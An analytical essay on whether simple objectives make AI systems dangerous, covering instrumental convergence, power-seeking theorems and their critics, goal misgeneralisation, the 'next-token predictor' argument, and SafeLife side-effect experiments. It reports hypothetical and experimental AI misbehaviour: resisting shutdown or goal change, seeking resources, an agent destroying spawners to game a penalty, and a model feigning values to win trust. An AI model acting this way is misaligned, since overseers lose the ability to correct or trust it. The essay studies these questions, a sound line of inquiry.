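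A short description of an outcome may also be no help in finding it. Someone in the exchange brought up the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The theorem is easy to state, but the known proofs are very long. Others answered that "try every possible proof until one works" is a short description of a proof. That is true, but the search would take far too long to finish. Checking every pattern in a 100-by-100 square is also infeasible, because there are about 10^3,010 of them. The best outcome under a simple goal can therefore have a low K and still be deep in Bennett's sense, because every short program for it takes extremely long to run. Tim's examples make more sense as illustrations of this kind of complexity.

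Finally, K(set of outcomes) may be very large in the real world, because the outcomes open to an agent depend on its surroundings, and listing them requires describing those surroundings. Tim made this point about civilisations that conquer a galaxy, arguing that specifying a particular one would take many bits and that those bits would come from the galaxy. If K(set of outcomes) is that large, the bound is too loose to show that the outcome would be simple.

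### A rule and an objective are different things

Step 2 wrongly treats an objective as the same kind of thing as Life's rule. Life's rule turns each board into exactly one next board, while an objective only gives each outcome a score. A person or machine must still use the scores to choose what to do. For example, a beginner and a champion at Go have the same objective but play very differently.

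Conway's prize in effect set a goal within Life, which was to find a finite pattern that grows without limit. The rule doesn't favour such patterns, and the offer included no method for building one. The MIT group searched for one. Wolfram describes most engineering in Life as starting with an objective, then either arranging known components or searching for new ones.

When a simple objective leads to complicated behaviour, the complication comes from the optimiser (whatever does the searching) and its surroundings. Go programs became elaborate because of their designers, their training, their opponents and the game itself. They are good evidence for step 3, so the argument doesn't need Life for that step. Life shows what happens when one fixed rule applies everywhere, which is weak evidence about what a search for high scores will find.

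The difference also makes objectives more worrying in one respect. Life's rule always has the same effect on a given board, but the behaviour an objective produces can change completely as the optimiser improves. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. A weaker system with the same objective might read the literature and suggest some compounds.

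Step 2 also assumes that a system pursues the objective its makers trained it on. It may instead learn a different goal that happened to score well in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that such a system remains competent. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down entire forests elsewhere.

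Tim's example about offspring has the same problem. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but most people don't try to have as many children as they can. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky calls the idea that humans try to maximise their reproductive fitness "exactly the opposite" of what evolutionary psychologists claim. He thinks selection gave people many separate desires, none derived from the others. The simple criterion did lead to complicated behaviour, but it isn't the goal of the people who behave that way.

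### Why simple goals might lead to danger

Life can support step 4 only as a claim about what is possible. Some patterns in Life are computers, but random boards settle into ash. Similarly, finding one simple objective that leads to disaster wouldn't show that such objectives are common. People who think they are common usually rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means.

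The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard formulation in 2012. Bostrom argues that achieving certain intermediate aims would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his examples as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, perfecting technology and acquiring resources.

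Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, compare this with guessing what a random stranger wants. We know almost nothing about the stranger's ambitions, but we can expect the stranger to value health and money, which help with nearly any ambition. The paper also explains why an agent would protect its goal. A system that wants paperclips will judge a proposed switch to thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, so it will probably reject the switch.

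The argument also needs Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent agent may therefore lack good goals and come into conflict with people who could switch it off or who control resources it needs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that almost any goal could cause a catastrophe in this way, and that tests designed to reveal intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, have already found them. It accepts that the danger would be small if somebody could specify a safety goal perfectly.

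The list has exceptions. Omohundro pointed out that an agent might add to its goals a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and let others see this desire in order to deter attacks. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals that can partly observe its goals might give up nearly all of its original goal, because being trusted or feared helps it survive. The means an agent adopts therefore depend on its surroundings as well as its goal. Miller and colleagues don't think this makes AI any less risky.

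### What the theorems on power prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). A small example shows how their argument works. An agent must choose between being switched off, which leaves it in state A for ever, and staying on, which lets it move to state B or C and remain there. The three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Of the six possible orders, being switched off is best in the two where A has the highest reward, and staying on is best in the other four. If staying on gave access to 99 states instead of two, being switched off would be best in only 1% of the possible orders.

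The theorem generalises this counting. Thorstad explains that it covers a world with finitely many states, each with a fixed reward. It applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, once some of the states have swapped labels. For any assignment of rewards, or any mixture of assignments, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favour the action with more options as favour the other. Being switched off usually counts as a single state with no way out, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

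Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average reward an agent could obtain from there if it acted perfectly:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the state now, and V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from that point on, including R(s). The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, which the agent can still affect, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. In the small example, the power of being switched off is 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The power of staying on is 8/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards at B and C.

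"Power" here means being in a good position to achieve whatever goal one has. The definition doesn't mention other agents, so the theorem doesn't prove that an agent would seek power over people. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents who care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything and acts perfectly, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges is unrealistic. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, therefore replaces perfect choice with a weaker condition, that changing some setting of the decision-maker can redirect it from one result to another. For example, a decision-maker might receive a number from 1 to 6 and choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the number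 from 1 to any other redirects it from A to B. A decision-maker that always chooses A can't be redirected. If a decision-maker can be redirected towards a larger set of results, most of its settings lead to that set, even if it isn't intelligent.

Turner later agreed with a critic on LessWrong that it had been a mistake to think about AI in terms of perfect behaviour under a reward function. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about systems that plan towards learned goals.

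### Whether the counting predicts anything

Thorstad's main criticism is that instrumental convergence combines claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help with most goals. A stronger one is that most agents would therefore seek it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that they would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

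He also argues that the count of rewards depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose we replace the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. Thorstad calls this Dreamland. In the small example, replacing A with ten such states would make the switched-off side best in 10 cases out of 12. If the theorem predicts behaviour, we could easily remove the danger by giving AI systems a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, we can't predict what it will do merely by counting states.

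This is a strong objection to treating the counts as probabilities. Defenders can reply that the outcomes an agent can bring about by staying on differ in how well they satisfy its goal, while Dreamland's states don't. That is plausible, but it assumes something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging rewards gives little evidence about which goals an agent is likely to have. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn both worked against it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of possible bad values without making any of them more likely. He expects training to work against bad goals in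 capable AI systems too. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused. The refusal is weak evidence, because a system can answer a question correctly without acting on its answer. But he is right that the theorem doesn't model training, which determines the goals a system ends up with.

Two other criticisms concern the kind of agent that the argument assumes. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that random desires would make certain choices only somewhat more likely. He also doubts that disempowering humans would always preserve an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the usual scenarios give an agent one overriding goal. It argues that humans and other evolved agents have no such goal, and that a truly intelligent AI system would have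 to be just as flexible. An agent with many goals can still want power, just as people with many goals want money, but some of its goals can limit what it will do for the others, as in Thorstad's bank example.

*The Veto Variable* replies to Gallow. It argues from premises about persistence that people's ability to override an AI system is a disadvantage to the system, whatever its goal is. Because it doesn't assume that goals are random, it avoids the problem of how to count them. But it concedes that it shows only the direction of an incentive and not its strength, so it can't predict what a system will do.

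Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more detailed partial defence, partly in response to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He measures an agent's power by the range of chances it can create, such as making one outcome certain or giving two outcomes an even chance. He assumes that agents choose whatever has the best expected result by their own goals. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent whose goals we don't know is more likely than not to prefer it. If that position extends the range in every direction, practically every agent will prefer it and will even accept a small enough risk to reach it. Survival usually fits this description, because a destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, while a surviving one can usually get roughly the same result by doing nothing.

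Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict which one an unknown agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two abilities. With ten possible outcomes, an agent could either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/4 and leave the others at 1/12 each. These are the expected results for two kinds of agent, where a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0:

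| What the agent's goal is like | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome's chance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good and one is bad | 1 | 11/12 | Rule out the bad one |
| One outcome is good and nine are bad | 1/9 | 1/4 | Raise the good one |

Which abilities give an agent more power depends partly on its goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from all-powerful and seeking power is risky. It predicts much more if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost at will. Most agents would want that power unless getting it required great sacrifices or they could already expect a very good result without it.

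One agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings alone, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, or that aligning them with human values will be difficult. The danger in step 4 therefore depends on what goals training produces and how much power the systems could gain, and Life has no bearing on either.

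### Why a simple goal might leave out what people value

Yudkowsky also expects simple goals to be dangerous because they leave out most of what people care about. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page he edited with others, quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and fair distribution. The page's thesis is that no short program can directly specify which outcomes are good.

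Arbital divides this into three claims, one of which is that good outcomes depend on many separate facts. Suppose somebody tells an AI system to create worthwhile happiness. It first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that all receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulation with friends who aren't real. Each correction adds something the system couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

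Another claim is that no clever principle will compress these facts. *Fake Utility Functions* describes people who want a superintelligence to maximise complexity. They reason that the bond between parent and child is complex, so the superintelligence would encourage mothers to love their children. Yudkowsky answers that a system really maximising complexity would look for something more complex than parental love.

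The last claim is that value is fragile, so a small omission can ruin the result. If a full specification of human values took 1,000 bytes, a system with only 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. For example, it might create everything that makes a life go well except a conscious being to live it.

Arbital supports the claim about compression with the same counting argument that shows most strings have no short description. The comparison is weak, because human values are not a random string. Many facts that once looked unrelated, such as the motions of the planets, turned out to follow from a few laws. The failure of actual proposals is better evidence, though it can't rule out future success.

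This worry is almost the reverse of the argument from Life, because a universe full of identical tiny programs would be too simple rather than too complicated. The bound on best outcomes fits this worry. If a short program can compute the scores for a goal, describing at least one of the best outcomes takes little more information than describing the set of possible outcomes. But describing that set may take an enormous amount of information, so the bound doesn't prove that a simple goal must fail to produce any future that people would want.

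Arbital makes an exception for indirect goals, in which a system learns what people value by observing or asking them. A short instruction might then be enough, because the long list of facts would come from people rather than the programmer. A concept that takes many pages to define from scratch may also be easy to specify to a system that already knows a lot about human life. But according to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule for turning observations of people into their true values.

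Some people argue that a few simple reward signals could be enough to produce humane values, as they seem to have done in humans. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain, so it has no room for a detailed account of friendship or justice. On this view, it supplies perhaps tens or hundreds of crude signals, each about as complicated as a rough face detector, and people learn the rest from their surroundings. AI designers would then need to find suitable signals instead of writing out everything people value.

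Humans show that this can work for at least one kind of learner, a human brain growing up among other people. We can't tell from this example which features of the brain or the upbringing are essential, or whether the same signals would have similar effects in a very different system. Evolution is also an awkward precedent for designers who want a system to adopt the goal they trained it on, because it selected for having offspring and produced people who care about music and use contraception.

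Testing whether training has worked is also hard, because a system can understand what people value without caring about it. Arbital warns that a system that gives surprisingly good answers to moral questions may only have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. To tell whether it cares about those values, researchers would need to know what it does when it no longer needs their trust.

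## The claim that a language model only predicts the next word

A popular argument for not worrying about AI also starts from a simple objective. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting how text continues, and some people conclude that they must be harmless:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. A system that only predicts the next word can't do anything complicated.
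3. A system that can't do anything complicated can't be dangerous.

A language model takes some text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Life is a counterexample to the reasoning behind step 2. Rendell's universal machine only follows a rule about live neighbours, just as a block does, but that doesn't limit what it can compute. We can describe one small step accurately without knowing what a long series of them will achieve. This doesn't show that language models do anything complicated, since most patterns in Life follow the same rule and don't.

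The models' record shows that step 2 is false. By September 2026, when Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) published *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, language models were writing software and solving mathematical problems. People were also using agents, which run a model many times with tools and a memory, for more complex tasks. Step 3 is doubtful too, because a very simple program can delete every file on a computer. And if a computer runs whatever commands a model writes, a model that accurately predicts what a skilled hacker would type next is carrying out an attack.

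### Three meanings of "only"

The word "only" in step 1 could refer to the arithmetic the machine performs, the objective it was trained on, or the procedure it learned.

| | In a language model | Closest counterpart in Life |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The same kinds of calculation for every token | The rule |
| Objective | Give a high probability to the token that actually comes next | A goal that a person sets, such as the one for Conway's prize |
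| Learned procedure | Whatever the network does to arrive at its prediction | A pattern that does a job, such as an adder |

A language model's arithmetic resembles Life's rule. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this arithmetic for the transformer, the type of network used in essentially all large language models. The network turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer it mixes information from different lists by taking weighted sums, then multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. These steps are the same for every text. A trained network differs from an untrained one only in its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, so the weights and the text together correspond to Life's starting pattern. Large models have billions of weights, so a trained network is not simple in the way that Life's 18-bit rule is.

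The training objective scores predictions without specifying how to make them, and predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes. Whoever wrote "8,633, 89, 97" could choose 89 and 97 first and then multiply them. A model reads 8,633 first, so it has to find the factors to predict the rest. Models won't manage this for very large primes.

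Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* is about the procedure a language model learns. Alexander compares training with evolution: selection for reproduction shaped human brains, but somebody doing a maths problem is thinking about maths. Similarly, training a network to predict tokens doesn't mean that its internal calculations are about which tokens usually follow which.

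His best evidence is a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. In training, it learned to represent this count as a position along a twisted curve in six dimensions. This is less wasteful than a separate internal feature for every possible count, and easier for the network to compare precisely than a single number. The network compares the count with the line's expected length by, in effect, rotating such curves.

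Alexander also discusses an objection from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that companies train their models further after the prediction stage, partly on people's ratings of their answers. Some of her readers replied that this only adds layers to a machine that still predicts tokens. The model does still produce one token at a time, but once training rewards answers that people rate highly, predicting text is no longer the only objective. Step 1 is therefore false if it is about the objective.

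One reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that the essay removes a bad reason for denying that models think, without showing that they do. Another objected that prediction doesn't account for a motive to produce one thing rather than another, and a third thought "impetus" still separated people from AI agents. Motive matters for step 3 because a system with no aims of its own has less reason to start trouble, but people can give an agent an aim by assigning it a task.

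Others argued about an experiment in which researchers asked models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. One reader thought the test unfair because the largest version, with 20 disks, takes over a million moves, far more than the models had room to write. Another replied that all the models of the time had failed by eight disks, which take only 255 moves. Such tests are much better evidence about the learned procedure than the phrase "next-token predictor", but they are hard to interpret. Even a model that got each move right 99 per cent of the time would complete all 255 only about 8 per cent of the time.

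### Language models as universal computers

Like Life, language models have also been proved Turing complete, though only under certain assumptions. The proofs rely on models writing out intermediate steps. In a single pass, a transformer works through the same number of layers however long the question is, and computer scientists believe this is too few for many problems. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if an idealised transformer can first write a number of tokens that grows as a fixed power of the question's length, it can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of that length. With unlimited text, it can imitate any Turing machine.

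Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many of these proofs need different models for longer texts, because they let the model store numbers more precisely or read more text at once as the text grows. A company, by contrast, releases one model with fixed limits. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), one proof from 2020 needs bits of precision in proportion to the storage the Turing machine uses.

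Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, avoided this problem by testing an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a Lag system, a simple kind of computer from 1963 that works on a string of symbols. In their version, each step reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If every rule just copies the first symbol, the string rotates, so ABC becomes BCA and then CAB. Other rules change the symbols as the string rotates.

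The researchers converted a universal Turing machine with 15 states into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. They put the rules in the model's prompt and checked that it gave the correct output for each one. The Lag system only applies these rules, so the model can carry out any computation by looking up one rule at a time. This method is about as practical as a computer built in Life. On a string of 100 symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one place to the right takes 980,400 steps, because signals have to go round the loop many times.

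The result assumes that the model always picks its most probable token, so its answers never vary. A program outside the model has to store the string and give the model two symbols at a time. The string must also be able to grow without limit, which is why 16 of the rules add two symbols instead of one.

What the system can compute depends on how the outside program handles the text. Cui and colleagues show that if this program keeps replacing old text with short summaries, the system has only a fixed amount of memory, like Rendell's first Turing machine, which had a fixed tape. If the outside program can itself run any program, the system is Turing complete whatever the model is like.

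Qiao and colleagues proved that a single transformer with fixed precision can't add 1 + 1 + 1 and so on correctly for every number of 1s, even if it writes out its steps. Rounding makes its record of positions repeat and turns very small weights into zero, so it can't distinguish all the sums. But they also proved that an agent built from such transformers can imitate any Turing machine by reading its memory, carrying out one step and saving the result.

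Another test gave three fairly small models 1,300 arithmetic problems. Working as agents, the models did one operation at a time, with tools that fetched and replaced numbers but did no arithmetic. On problems with 30 operations, they were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate this way than when answering in one go. On short problems, working as agents sometimes made them no more accurate or less accurate, because each extra step could add a mistake.

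These theorems refute the claim that producing one token at a time limits what a system can compute. They are little help in predicting what a trained model will do, because far cruder systems are universal too. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that, with the same outside program, even a look-up table based on sequences of just four symbols can imitate any Turing machine. Some people dismiss language models as look-up tables. *against llm reductionism* rejects that description, but even if it were accurate, it would not rule out universal computation.

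In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans showed that a network doesn't need training to perform universal computation. They left its weights at their random starting values and trained other networks to translate symbols into its inputs and its outputs back into symbols. With a suitable translation, the untrained network applied all 1,857 rules of a slightly smaller universal Lag system. A critic could object, as Durand and Róka did to careless definitions of universality in Life, that some of the computing went into choosing the translation.

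They conclude that training adds no computational power but makes a model easier to program, because people can instruct it in ordinary language. They also argue that when a model fails at a task, it is in principle because nobody has found the right prompt. This is true in the same sense that a random board in Life fails to compute pi because it has the wrong starting pattern. A prompt that spells out a program can make a model run it, but people need to know what the model does with the prompts they actually write.

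### What models learn from cellular automata

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Zhang, Patel and colleagues studied what a model learns when it is trained only to predict a cellular automaton. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each on one eight-bit rule for a row of cells, the type of rule Finzi and colleagues also used. Each training example showed 100 cells over 60 generations, and the model had to predict the row one or five generations ahead.

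The researchers then froze each network except its input and output layers, which they retrained for three new tasks. The first was an easy puzzle in which squares changed colour in a fixed order. The second was a harder puzzle in which shapes changed colour, turned and moved all at once. The third was to predict the next move in games between strong chess players.

Most models eventually solved both puzzles, so the researchers compared how quickly they reached 80 per cent accuracy. On all three tasks, models tended to do better if their rule produced data that was harder to compress. Rules with complicated but structured behaviour gave the best results in chess. Some chaotic rules, such as 105 and 150, gave poor results in chess and on the harder puzzle. The researchers concluded that the best training data lies between order and chaos.

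Every model could have succeeded in its original training by learning the eight-bit rule and applying it to the latest row alone. But models trained on more complex data gave more weight to the last ten rows (a correlation of 0.66). The researchers think these models learned more elaborate procedures that were also useful for other tasks.

The results show that the same objective and equally short rules can lead to networks with different abilities. They don't establish the researchers' much broader conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity. The puzzles were small, and the retrained layers learned chess from human games. The supposed peak between order and chaos depends on a few chaotic rules that did badly, while chaotic rules as a group did better than simple ones. The weight a model gives to earlier rows doesn't show how it uses them.

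Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested a more practical version of the idea. They generated sequences on a 12 by 12 grid of cells with ten possible states, using a small random neural network as the rule. Each sequence had a different rule, so the model had to infer it from the earlier generations. The models trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences before ordinary training on text, code or mathematics.

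Models with up to three billion weights then learned up to 1.6 times as fast as models without the first stage, and usually finished 4 to 6 per cent better on a standard measure of prediction. Training first on the automata even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The effect on reasoning was less consistent. On a set of school maths problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. These results are stronger evidence that predicting simple rules teaches something general, but the models still needed ordinary text to learn language.

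### Finding a rule for a wanted result

Those experiments started with a rule and examined what a network learned from the rule's behaviour. The inverse problem is to find a rule that produces a given behaviour. Conway's group did this by hand over about eighteen months. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent, the method that trains language models, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

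Their rules are circuits of logic gates, which can't change slightly because each gate performs one distinct operation, such as AND or OR. The researchers therefore gave each gate a probability for each of the 16 possible operations on two inputs, and replaced the operations with smooth formulas, such as a × b for AND and a + b − ab for OR. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable operation.

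The method learned Life's rule perfectly from the 512 possible arrangements of a three-by-three square, using 336 working gates. The researchers then trained a rule to turn a random grid of 16 by 16 cells into a checkerboard in 20 generations, scoring only the final grid. The resulting rule uses five gates and also worked on a grid four times as wide. When the researchers disabled some cells and switched them on again, the rule restored the pattern, although the training had never rewarded repairs.

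More irregular pictures required larger circuits, and the outline of a lizard took 577 gates. Training was unstable and needed a lot of adjustment, so the method may not work for much more complicated behaviour.

A person can read a circuit of five gates and see how it works. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) points out that people can also identify the parts of a machine in Life by looking at the grid, whereas the dense connections in neural networks make their hidden layers hard to interpret. The developers of a language model know its arithmetic exactly and chose its objective, but they have to investigate the procedure it learned afterwards, as Anthropic's researchers did with line breaks.

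## Experiments with simple rewards in a world that runs on Life

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) put a learning agent on a board that follows Life's rule and rewarded it for a simple task. (This is Carroll Wainwright, not the Robert Wainwright who followed random boards in the 1970s.) They wanted to know whether the agent would, without being told to, leave alone the patterns that gave it no reward.

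### The game and its reward

The agent takes up one cell. At each step it can move to a neighbouring cell, or create or remove one live cell beside it, while the board advances generation by generation. In some levels the task is to remove red live cells, for one point each. In others it is to fill blue squares with live cells, for three points each. The agent loses the points again if red cells come back or a filled square empties, and it gets one extra point for reaching the exit. If V is the number of points a board is worth, the reward for a step on the main task is

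V(board after the step) − V(board before the step)

An agent therefore can't run up a score by filling and emptying the same square.

Green live cells are worth nothing, and they often lie beside or among the red cells and blue squares. All the colours follow Life's rule, so removing one red cell can change the neighbour counts of nearby green cells, and the disturbance may spread. The agent can do damage just by walking past, because the cells around it can't be born or die while it is there. Without this feature, an isolated live cell placed by the agent would die at once. If the agent stops in line with a blinker, next to one end, that end stays alive when it should die, while the other end dies and two new cells are born as usual. This leaves a four-cell T, which goes on changing.

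Levels can also include walls, crates that the agent can push, and spawners, which randomly create live cells beside them. A fence with a wall at every third cell is enough to contain a spawner's debris, because a birth just outside the fence would need three live neighbours in a row along it, and one of any three consecutive cells in the fence is a wall.

### How the test measures damage

The damage score compares the green cells on the board the agent leaves with those on the same board if the agent had done nothing. Because two runs with spawners differ by chance, the test runs each version for another 1,000 generations and records how much of that time each cell is green.

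It then finds the way to turn one of these maps into the other with the smallest total penalty, as if moving piles of earth. Adding or removing one cell's worth of green has a penalty of 1. Moving it d cells has a penalty of tanh(d/5), which is about 0.2 for one cell, 0.76 for five and almost 1 for twenty. The penalty is therefore 4 for destroying a block and about 0.8 for shifting it sideways by one cell. Knocking a blinker one generation out of step has no penalty, because each of its cells is still green for the same share of the time.

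Wainwright and Eckersley used this score only for testing. They would have considered it cheating to penalise harm to green cells during training, because designers can't list every side effect in advance and a safe agent has to avoid the unlisted ones.

Each type of test has 100 fixed levels on boards of 26 by 26 cells. The agents trained on other levels made by the same program. The exit opens once the agent has done half its task, so it can skip any part it can't do safely.

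### What the agents learned

The first agents trained on the reward alone, using a standard method that adjusts a small neural network to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. They were competent within two million steps. Early in training, their side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent as they learned to concentrate on their targets. After that, they became better and faster at the task, but their side effects did not fall any further.

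Wainwright and Eckersley then added a simple penalty. The agent paid a fixed number of points for every cell that changed from its starting state and got them back if the cell was restored. The agent's own cell and its targets didn't count. These are the average scores on the test levels, as percentages of the highest possible for each level:

| Task | Score | No penalty | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1.0 | Penalty 1.5 |
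|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill blue squares, no spawners | Task done | 48 | 48 | 42 | 26 |
| | Damage to green | 35 | 33 | 21 | 13 |
| Remove red cells, no spawners | Task done | 76 | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| | Damage to green | 27 | 21 | 19 | 12 |
| Fill blue squares, with spawners | Task done | 48 | 39 | 29 | 3 |
| | Damage to green | 27 | 22 | 23 | 7 |
| | Change to yellow | 9 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| Remove red cells, with spawners | Task done | 76 | 70 | 29 | 1 |
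| | Damage to green | 28 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| | Change to yellow | 9 | 91 | 87 | 11 |

Without spawners, a penalty of 1.0 noticeably reduced the damage, with a fairly small drop in task performance. Higher penalties mostly made the agents do less of everything.

The penalty failed on boards with spawners. These boards keep changing by themselves, so the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, and those penalties mask the effect of the reward. The yellow cells in the table are the spawners' random growth. A score of about 10 for these cells is normal even if the agent never touches them, because two random runs don't match exactly. In the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised that score to 91. The penalty was a simple objective meant as a safety measure, but it had the unintended effect of training the agent to destroy the spawners, since the board stays closer to how it started when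 they can't produce new patterns.

In a third kind of test, the agent only had to reach the exit. In its way were green oscillators, which break when disturbed, and yellow random regions, which grow back. A careful agent would walk through the yellow regions, but the trained agents tended to go through the green oscillators, which were easier to cross. Without a penalty, they reached the exit in 64 per cent of attempts. A penalty of only 0.1 cut this to 6.7 per cent and didn't reduce the damage.

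### Why the agents did damage

Wainwright and Eckersley attribute the damage to the agents' mistakes and to a reward that gave them no reason to be careful. They think the reward matters more, and the training record supports this, because the damage didn't keep falling as the agents improved, as it should have if mistakes were the main cause. Mistakes could still account for a large part of the damage, though, since even the best agents did only about half of the filling task.

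The SafeLife agent broke green patterns because they were in its way and breaking them carried no penalty. Nothing in this behaviour resembles scheming. The network had four layers and no memory of earlier steps, and there was nobody on the board to deceive. SafeLife also does not test instrumental convergence, since it has no off switch to avoid and nothing to hoard.

Because the world runs on Life, small disturbances do lasting harm in it, as they do to the machines that people build in Life. An equally indifferent agent can walk through a yellow region and leave no trace, so the damage required a fragile world as well as a reward that didn't penalize harm. We can infer little about other settings from how often the damage happened, because Wainwright and Eckersley chose levels that would produce plenty of side effects.

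### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried a penalty that doesn't refer to the starting board. Breaking a factory's equipment is bad partly because it limits whatever anyone might want to make there later. They therefore penalised the agent for changing its own ability to earn a second reward, unrelated to the task. With one such reward, the formula is

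R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a on board s. Q(s, a) is the most the agent could collect of the second reward if it took that action and then pursued only that reward. Q(s, nothing) is the same amount if the agent first does nothing for a step. λ sets the size of the penalty. AUP stands for attainable utility preservation.

Suppose the agent could collect 10 points of the second reward after doing nothing, but only 6 after breaking a green pattern. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for breaking the pattern is 0.4 points. An action that let the agent collect 14 would bring the same penalty, so in principle the method also discourages an agent from gaining power to achieve other ends.

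Changes that are easy to undo cost little. Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount for delay, set to 0.97 in these experiments. A change that takes one step to undo can alter the value by at most 1, while one that can never be undone can alter it by up to about 33. The penalty for changed cells does not depend on how easily a change can be undone.

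The second reward was based on images of the board. The researchers collected images of what the agent saw as it moved at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a network to compress each image into a single number, which served as the reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to increase this number and the remaining 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty. In the table, the plain agent was trained without any penalty.

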